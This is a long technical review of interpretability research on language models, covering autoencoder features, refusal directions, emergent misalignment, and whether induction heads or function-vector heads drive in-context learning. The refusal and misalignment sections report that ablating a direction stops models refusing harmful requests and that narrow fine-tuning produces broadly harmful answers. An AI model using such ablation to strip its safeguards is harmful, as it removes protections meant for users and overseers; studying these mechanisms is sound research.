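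The choice of autoencoder made a larger difference than model size. Single-word features were 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B, where the standard search found almost none. But the Llama autoencoders had been converted from one activation rule to another, which changed the activations that the search relied on. When Cho and colleagues searched by decoder direction instead, they found 2,872 candidates in Llama. All of them were active on the expected word at least once, and ablating them lowered that word's logit in 88.3% of cases. The second search selects from the top 1% of each layer, so it can't measure how common these features are, but it does show that the Llama autoencoders contain single-word features that the first search missed.

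The autoencoder also affected how important a feature seemed. With the Llama autoencoders, the model's ranking of the target word recovered in the same layer after 96–98% of ablations. With most of the Gemma autoencoders, it recovered after 62–71%. Two types of autoencoder trained on the same Gemma models also gave different results, so a researcher should repeat an ablation with a second autoencoder before concluding that two models use a feature differently.

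### Is refusal a single direction?

Some explanations avoid autoencoders by tracing a behaviour to one direction in the model's activations. The best-known example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on another. Removing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Lan and colleagues note that the work covered 13 models.

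The researchers extracted a direction separately in each model. They found that each model has some direction with this effect, which is a form of weak universality, but the result doesn't show that the models share the same direction.

That claim failed in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three estimates of the direction on requests not used to compute them. Removing the first reversed only 4% of refusals, and removing the second reversed none. Removing the third stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model's output incoherent. Without a check on coherence, this result could have been mistaken for a successful prediction. The test doesn't rule out every possible direction, but the method that worked in earlier models didn't work in this one.

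Even where one direction controls refusal, it may not be the whole mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

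The direction may also be specific to harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that 32 refused harmful prompts and 32 answered harmless ones were enough to recover nearly the same direction each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the full estimate. But a direction computed from refusals of harmless prompts had a similarity of only 0.39 to a reference direction for harmful ones. An explanation based on the direction for harmful requests may therefore predict unnecessary refusals poorly.

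### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted "misalignment directions" from models fine-tuned on different datasets and found them very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This suggested that one direction might explain the behaviour in general.

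In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on a wider range of datasets. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models and compared the resulting directions within each model.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
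| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets consisted of advice or ordinary conversation, but not when one consisted of code. Removing another model's direction could make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Li, Dai and colleagues didn't report the effect of removing a random direction, so it isn't clear how much of the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction.

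They propose predicting harmfulness instead from how close a question is to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This is impressive for a measure that uses only the model before fine-tuning, but the figure is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best layer for each combination. Distance also failed to predict how harmfulness changed when they added a few random tokens to a question. The correlations were between −0.06 and −0.12, while those for the misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 depending on the model.

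Models fine-tuned on similar data may share components as well as a direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model.

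| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before replacement | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads did better than all ten random sets in every copy, without making the answers less coherent. The effect was much weaker for medical advice, where random replacement alone accounted for about a third of the drop.

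Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another, which restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is direct evidence that the heads function similarly in all three copies, though it comes from only nine prompts.

All three copies started from the same weights and learned from advice, and Li, Dai and colleagues also found similar directions for that kind of data. A harder test would be to fine-tune a fourth copy on insecure code and replace the same three heads. If this reduced misalignment much more than replacing random heads did, the copies would share part of a mechanism even where their directions differ.

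## Testing the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

A language model can use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and measure it in two ways. One is few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", and the model must continue with "slow". The other is how much better the model predicts ordinary text as it gets further into a document.

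Olsson and colleagues credited induction heads with most in-context learning, but their strongest evidence came from small models. Researchers who later tested larger models found support for part of the claim, but also found that few-shot learning depends mainly on a different kind of head.

### The original claim and its evidence

An induction head, strictly defined, only copies. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models the same heads also do a fuzzy version of this, in which the earlier passage only has to resemble the current one. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that copied random sequences and also helped translate between English, French and German. Another head handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

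To measure in-context learning, they compared the model's loss early and late in a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The measure, now usually called the token-loss difference, is

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

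This measure rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. It happened in models of very different sizes, but not in models with one layer, which can't form induction heads.

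They graded their own evidence for each class of model:

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" draws its strong causal evidence from ablations, which were run only on small models. For large models, it relies mostly on timing, with about 15 checkpoints per model. The paper also suggests a rival explanation, that the phase change may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads and other mechanisms would then appear together, and in a large model the other mechanisms might account for more of the in-context learning.

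### Function vector heads

A year later, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a candidate for such a mechanism. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, they scored each head to find those whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates.

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and average the head's output at the final token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt reads "hot: small, big: cold, fast:" and no longer demonstrates the task.
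3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

If the probability of "slow" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's score on that prompt is 0.06. The heads with the highest average scores across tasks are the function vector (FV) heads. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

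A function vector can make a model perform a task without examples. Todd and colleagues tested this on six tasks, using only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. Given just the questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered 5.5% of them correctly. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

The induction score measures where a head attends on repeated random tokens, whereas the FV score measures how the head's output affects the answer. A head can score well on both, and Todd and colleagues noticed that FV heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would.

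### Comparing the two kinds of head

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and FV heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. It used 26 tasks to find the FV heads and another 19 to measure the effect of ablations. Each prompt contained ten examples and a question.

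They first checked whether induction heads and FV heads were distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the FV score.

They then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Ablating FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, and as the number of ablated heads grew, the two effects converged.

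The correlation between the scores could explain this convergence. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so ablating the top 2% by induction score removes about 20 heads, probably including few FV heads. Ablating the top 10% removes about 102, probably including many of the FV heads.

To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. They spared heads in the top 2% by FV score when ablating induction heads, and heads in the top 2% by induction score when ablating FV heads. The table summarises the results for models with more than 1 billion parameters.

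| Ablated heads | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | About the same as ablating random heads | Larger than for FV heads |
| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large drop | Smaller than for induction heads |

This is a double dissociation, so generic damage can't explain it.

The two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap widened with model size. For token-loss difference, the gap narrowed with size, although induction heads still mattered more. Below 160 million parameters, neither ablation changed the token-loss difference much more than ablating random heads did. That fits poorly with the strong causal evidence that Olsson and colleagues reported for small models, but they studied different models and didn't exempt any heads from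 ablation.

The comparison favours FV heads partly because of how the researchers chose the heads. The FV score measures how much a head affects few-shot answers, so heads chosen this way are likely to matter for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The induction score measures where a head attends, and some heads with high scores may have little effect on any output. Choosing both kinds by their causal effects would be fairer, with induction heads scored by how much they help the model copy.

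The random baseline may also understate the importance of induction heads. As described, the random sets could include FV heads, while the induction sets always excluded the top ones. Ablating a random 20% of the heads in Pythia-6.9B would remove about four of the top 20 FV heads. If ablating induction heads does as much damage without removing any of those 20, induction heads may matter more than comparable heads. The random sets should exclude the same FV heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) takes a similar precaution, drawing its random heads only from outside the top 300 by induction score.

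Neither problem is likely to reverse the main result, because the drop from ablating FV heads was large and persisted when the top induction heads were intact.

### From induction heads to FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the final FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their FV scores rose. None of the final induction heads had started out as FV heads.

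Induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that some heads later replace with a better one. Or these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the stepping-stone account, because FV heads with low induction scores still matter a lot for few-shot accuracy. But some FV heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every FV head.

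FV heads also can't easily explain the early gains in few-shot accuracy. Those gains began at about the same time as induction heads appeared, some 15,000 steps before FV heads did. If induction heads explain them, ablating induction heads at step 8,000 should reduce few-shot accuracy by much more than ablating random heads, and the difference should shrink later in training. This prediction is untested because the ablations used only finished models.

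### How a planned test would have caught the problem

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the earlier conclusion to the metric, the correlation between the two kinds of head, and the use of small models. They consider the metric the most important. A researcher could have guarded against all three by writing down a prediction before running the ablations.

| Source of the problem | Prediction to write down | Result that would contradict it |
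|---|---|---|
| Token-loss difference stood in for few-shot learning | Ablating induction heads lowers both measures by more than ablating matched random heads | Only the token-loss difference falls by more |
| Induction heads resemble FV heads | Induction heads do most of the damage even when the ablation spares heads that also do another job | The extra damage disappears when those heads are spared |
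| The causal evidence came from small models | The damage, relative to random heads, is at least as large at 7 billion parameters as at 70 million | The damage shrinks towards the random baseline as models grow |

The difference between two losses does not reflect damage that affects both equally. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. An ablation that raises both losses by 0.3 makes the model worse everywhere but leaves the difference at 0.4. An ablation that raises only the later loss by 0.3 cuts the difference to 0.1. The second ablation seems far more important by this metric, although it does less damage overall.

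Olsson and colleagues knew that the two meanings of in-context learning were different. They chose the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, and acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. The mistake was to treat evidence about one ability as evidence about the other. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) later found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that the measure mostly reflects copying, and that models can learn few-shot tasks without the phase change.

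The correlated heads would have been harder to notice in 2022, when nobody had described FV heads. But researchers could have tested the explanation without knowing the rival mechanism. They could have ranked every head by its causal effect on few-shot tasks, then checked how many of the top heads were induction heads. A low share would have shown that the explanation was incomplete.

Ablations in larger models can test whether the claim holds there, and they require no new concepts. Without them, the claim about large models depended on the assumption that the mechanism stays the same as models grow. Olsson and colleagues stated this assumption and warned that it could be wrong.

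### What survives for copying

The evidence for induction heads is strongest when the model has to copy text exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguished token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They chose both kinds by their causal effect on copying, which avoids comparing an attention score with a causal one.

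In Llama-2-7B, ablating token induction heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Ablating concept induction heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either type of head can copy them. The results were similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

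With 32 token induction heads ablated, models often paraphrased text they were supposed to copy. For example, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single-line expression. How important the heads seem again depends on the metric, since a score for exact copying would have counted this as a failure, while a score for meaning might have shown little change.

Induction heads also matter for some few-shot tasks in large models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated the top 1% and 3% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared the results with those from ablating random heads in the same layers. In one task, the model saw ten examples of four-letter sequences, labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters and "Bar" if they didn't. In another, it had to recognise pairs containing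 a fruit and an animal. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, where guessing would get 50%.

| Task, with ten examples | Intact model | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Pairs of word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

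Another experiment left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Doing this to the top 3% of heads cut accuracy on repeated letters to 58.7%, nearly as low as full ablation did. The damage from ablation therefore came largely from losing that attention pattern.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that results like these may come from induction heads that are also FV heads, since Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for the overlap. That may be part of the explanation, and blocking attention to earlier labels could also disrupt an FV head. But if Llama-3-8B resembles the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, its top 3% of induction heads would include few of its FV heads.

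The tasks may explain more of the disagreement. In the letter and word-pair tasks, the right label is always in the prompt, so a head can help by finding a similar example and copying its label. In a task like giving antonyms, the answer is usually a word that isn't in the prompt. Induction heads may matter in large models mainly when the model can copy the answer. Researchers could test this by running both kinds of task on the same model, ablating the same heads each time and leaving the top FV heads intact.

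Results are inconsistent even on the letter tasks. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating three induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B improved performance on tasks of this type. Its ablations set the heads' attention to zero, whereas Crosbie and Shutova used mean ablation, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

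### What survives for predicting later tokens

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations with exclusion on three new models of up to 3 billion parameters. In all three, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. The importance of both kinds of head varied with the architecture, and induction heads mattered more in models that copy or reuse layers.

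Their most informative result is the damage at each position in a text. With 9% of heads ablated, the damage from losing FV heads appeared early in the text and then levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. This is what we would expect from the example with the two losses. FV heads help at both the 50th and the 500th token, so much of their contribution cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other.

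In the model with a standard architecture, FV heads remained more important than induction heads even late in the text. The larger effect of induction heads on the token-loss difference therefore means that their contribution grows more over the text than that of FV heads, not that they contribute more to predicting late tokens. The original claim holds in this narrower form, but these ablations don't establish that induction heads account for most of the improvement in large models.

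### Checks with stricter controls

Even for copying, ablating an induction head does not always have a clearly larger effect than ablating a random head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the effect with the effects of ablating 24 random heads. The models had to continue an artificial repeated sequence. The effect was statistically significant in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Because the test removed only one induction head, others may have preserved the GPT-2 models' ability to copy.

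With 24 random heads, the lowest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04. All three significant results had this value, although the effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the random average in OPT-125M and only 2.1 in Pythia-410M. More random draws would show how much the strength of the evidence differs.

Saldaña Ulloa also ablated the MLP in the same layer as the induction head, which did as much damage as ablating the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. This shows that a large drop after ablating a head is not enough to establish attention as the main mechanism. It doesn't show that the MLP carries out induction, because an MLP in that model has about 16 times as many weights as a single head, and removing it may disrupt almost everything the model does. Ablating MLPs in other layers would help show whether this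 one has a special role.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) found that ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than matched random ablations did. The models had 130 million to 1 billion parameters, so this result is compatible with the finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot learning in larger models. The paper also found that training data designed to strengthen induction heads didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. A head's high induction score is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on that head.

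The FV explanation needs the same scrutiny. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) examined candidate FV heads in three Pythia models on tasks where the model had to infer a rule for labelling pairs of numbers. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the right label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it. On one task in Pythia-410M, ablating the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together had almost no effect.

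Someone who ablated only the combined group would have concluded that these heads don't matter. Yin and Steinhardt also ablated induction heads as a group, so the ones that seemed no more important than random heads may matter too. To find out, a researcher could measure on one set of prompts whether each induction head helps or hurts the right answer, then ablate the helpful and harmful heads separately on another set. The researcher would have to measure the heads' roles again for each new task, because one group of cancellers that Wang found supported the right answer on an antonym task.

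## Training a model without the proposed mechanism

Ablating a component of a trained model tests whether the model uses it, but not whether the model needed it to learn. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction heads helps a model develop function vector heads. If so, ablating the induction heads at the end of training would do little harm, even if few-shot learning could never have developed without them.

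Ablation can also make a useless component look necessary. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compares such a component to the human tailbone. The component may form early in training and lose its purpose, while later parts of the network still depend on its usual output. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that ablating a component of the final model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint.

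A more direct test is to train a new model in which the mechanism can't form, or in which training does little to favor it, and see whether the capability develops. The parts of this model have all trained together, so none of them receives the unfamiliar activations that an ablation causes. But training takes a lot of compute, about 576 GPU-hours for one run of the 1-billion-parameter model described below, so these studies often compare only one or a few runs.

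### Ways to prevent or encourage a mechanism

| Method | What the researcher changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Masking part of the loss | Ignores errors on tokens that the mechanism would predict | The model gets less training signal |
| Penalising a component | Adds a term to the loss that rises when heads show the mechanism's pattern | The model does the same job with a different pattern |
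| Restricting parameters | Lets only some weights change | It is hard to do outside very small models |
| Changing the architecture | Makes the mechanism easier, harder or unnecessary | The change affects other mechanisms too |
| Changing the data | Adds text that exercises the mechanism | The added text displaces ordinary text |

Before settling on masking the loss, Şahin and colleagues tried to penalise induction heads by adding the heads' average induction score to the loss. This lowered the scores, but the model could still copy random sequences because it had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

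A researcher has to check that the new model lacks the mechanism's function, not just its usual attention pattern. For induction heads, this means testing whether the model can copy.

### HAPAX

The method that worked takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. HAPAX trains a model in the normal way but leaves some tokens out of the loss:

ignore token j if the pair (token j − 1, token j) has already appeared in the text

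In "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr Dursley", the second "D", "urs" and "ley" don't count, because each follows the same token it followed the first time. If the second sentence began with "Mr Potter" instead, "Potter" would count.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model from the same seed, both using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia architecture. Both were trained on 41.7 billion tokens, but the HAPAX model's loss excluded 31.7% of them. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

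A third model, trained as a control, ignored the same number of tokens as the HAPAX model, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens it ignored, not how many.

They then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt had five examples. In tasks with few possible labels, the right label may still appear among the examples by chance, so they repeated the test without that label in the examples. The table gives average accuracy.

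| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, label kept out | HAPAX, label kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
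| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Şahin and colleagues conclude that this kind of few-shot learning can develop even when copying is greatly reduced. The averages support this conclusion, but neither average compares the two models fairly.

The standard prompts favour a model that copies labels, which probably explains most of the sharp fall on the sentence-level tasks (sorting news by topic, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions). Prompts that leave out the right label penalise such a model instead. The sentiment task has only two labels, positive and negative, so all five examples in these prompts carry the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because it copied the label it saw.

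Besides removing the reward for copying, HAPAX rewards the model for avoiding repetition. When a word reappears, the token after it counts towards the loss only if that token has never followed the word earlier in the text, so the model can lower its loss by ruling out earlier continuations. It seems to have learned to do so, since six of its ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the right token in the copying test, compared with two in the ordinary model. A tendency to avoid repetition would also explain why its accuracy on sentiment rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the right label was missing from the examples.

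The tasks on word forms and meanings give the fairest comparison because their answers almost never repeat. Keeping the label out made no real difference on these tasks, and the HAPAX model did better with or without it. The same was true of translation, but both models translated so poorly that the result means little.

A stricter version of HAPAX also left tokens out of the loss when a merely similar pair had appeared earlier. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and lowered copying accuracy by 89%. Average few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9% with standard prompts and 12.8% with the label kept out. But on naming capitals, the model scored 29.1%, about the same as the ordinary model's 29.6%, so some few-shot ability remains with very little copying. The lower average is harder to interpret because the model had also lost more than half of its training signal.

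The main results come from a single seed. Their margins of error, about half a percentage point on the overall averages, cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so the difference between 20.6% and 19.5% could be due to chance. Şahin and colleagues trained two more seeds on different hardware and with a different number format. In both, few-shot accuracy with the label kept out stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then rose in the HAPAX and ordinary models together. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The HAPAX model scored 25.2% on standard prompts and 30.3% with the label kept out, compared with 23.0% and 18.4% for the ordinary model.

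These results are good evidence that a model can learn tasks from examples without first suddenly forming many strong induction heads. They also count against the strongest form of the stepping-stone account, because function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for its answers. They don't show that a model with no induction at all could do the same, because the HAPAX model kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy. The gap had been wider at step 5,000.

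### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues used a penalty to test a different mechanism in BERT, a model that learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to one it is grammatically related to, such as from a verb to its object. In normal training these heads appeared abruptly, and accuracy rose soon afterwards on a grammar test called BLiMP. In BLiMP, the model picks the correct one of two nearly identical sentences, so guessing gets 50%.

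To find out whether the heads caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues changed the loss:

new loss = normal loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative one promotes it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of general language tasks.

| Training | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | GLUE |
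|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Attention promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Attention suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the attention pattern was suppressed throughout training, grammar scores did not rise suddenly. The suppressed model still scored 0.67, keeping about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. They acknowledge that the model eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

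It is also unclear how specific the damage was. Suppression lowered the grammar score by 0.07 and the GLUE score by 0.05, and made the model worse at its basic task of filling in words. Any penalty that stops heads from attending to useful words might do the same. A fair control would penalise attention between an equal number of unrelated words, with λ set to raise the loss by the same amount.

The results depended heavily on when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty. With the penalty in place, the models' loss fell abruptly at around 6,000 steps, which suggests that they had learned an alternative strategy. Lifting the penalty well before then made the grammatical attention appear sooner and more strongly than usual and slightly improved the model's performance, though this advantage disappeared with longer training. When the penalty was lifted long afterwards, the attention pattern never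 made its usual jump. Lifting it during the switch to the alternative strategy produced the worst models.

The effect of an intervention on induction heads also depends on its timing. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight in training to tokens that induction can predict. In some periods this made induction heads form sooner, but when applied too early it delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. A researcher who intervenes in only one period could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether the mechanism helps.

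### Making induction heads easier to form

Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by making it easier to form, as well as by preventing it. If induction heads produce an ability, a change that helps them form should also make the ability appear sooner, or in models that normally lack it.

Olsson and colleagues tested this with an architecture they call "smeared keys". A single attention layer normally can't do induction, because the key at each position contains no information about the token before it. Their change mixes the two:

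new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. In the Dursley example, the key at "urs" now includes part of the key for "D", so a head at the second "D" can attend to "urs" without relying on an earlier layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This result is better evidence than the failure of ordinary one-layer models, which lack many abilities besides induction. But smeared keys help with anything that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. A control could mix in the key from three positions back, which adds as much information but doesn't help a head find the next token. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They also measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference,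 which mostly reflects copying, so the experiment provides little evidence about few-shot learning.

In a very small model, researchers can go further and train nothing but the mechanism. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, used a two-layer transformer that reads pairs of items and labels and must give the label for one of the items. If its input vectors have length D, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. They proved that, under their assumptions, training moves all these weights along only 19 directions. Three of these directions account for the finished induction head:

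- One makes each label attend to the item before it.
- One makes the final item attend to the label that followed the same item earlier.
- One outputs that label.

When Muşat and colleagues let only these three directions change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than in normal training. In this setting, the induction head can develop without help from other mechanisms. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the items and labels are random vectors, and an induction head solves the task perfectly. In natural text, other mechanisms could help the induction head or compete with it.

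Sabry and Belz changed the training data without changing the model. They inserted snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Early in training, half of the natural passages had a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models received snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. Models of the same size had the same number of training updates, and each result is an average over three seeds.

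Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening induction heads doesn't reliably improve few-shot learning. Their results at 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters fit this conclusion. At 0.5 billion, for example, the model trained on repeated snippets scored 23.9 on standard benchmarks, and the model trained only on natural text scored 23.6. But at 1 billion, the largest size, the natural-text model had stronger induction heads and more of them (12 versus 6), and it was clearly better at simple few-shot tasks. The results at this size therefore aren't evidence that stronger induction heads fail to help, because training on the snippets didn't strengthen them.

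The snippets also replaced ordinary text. At 0.5 billion parameters, perplexity on natural text was 17.9 with repeated snippets and 16.0 without. Stronger induction heads may have helped with few-shot tasks while the missing text did harm. Replacing the same amount of text with random tokens that never repeat would show how much harm to expect.

Sabry and Belz add that the natural-text models depended more on their induction heads. At 1 billion parameters, ablating the top heads lowered few-shot scores by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 8.7% to 14.5% in the others. The order was the same at the smaller sizes, but the results were noisy. In the smallest natural-text model, ablating random heads improved the score by 17%.

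### Giving copying its own component

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, made induction heads less necessary by adding a component that copies. At each step it assigns a probability to every earlier position in the text. The model then combines the tokens at those positions with its normal prediction:

final probability = (1 − λ) × normal probability + λ × copying probability

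The model sets λ for each token. If λ is 0.6 and the two probabilities for "urs" are 0.1 and 0.9, the final probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58.

At 1.7 billion parameters, these models had only 4 induction heads in the rest of the network, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. They still copied random sequences better than ordinary models and did slightly better on standard benchmarks. On few-shot tasks with long prompts, the score rose from 20.7 to 28.3 in the models with full attention.

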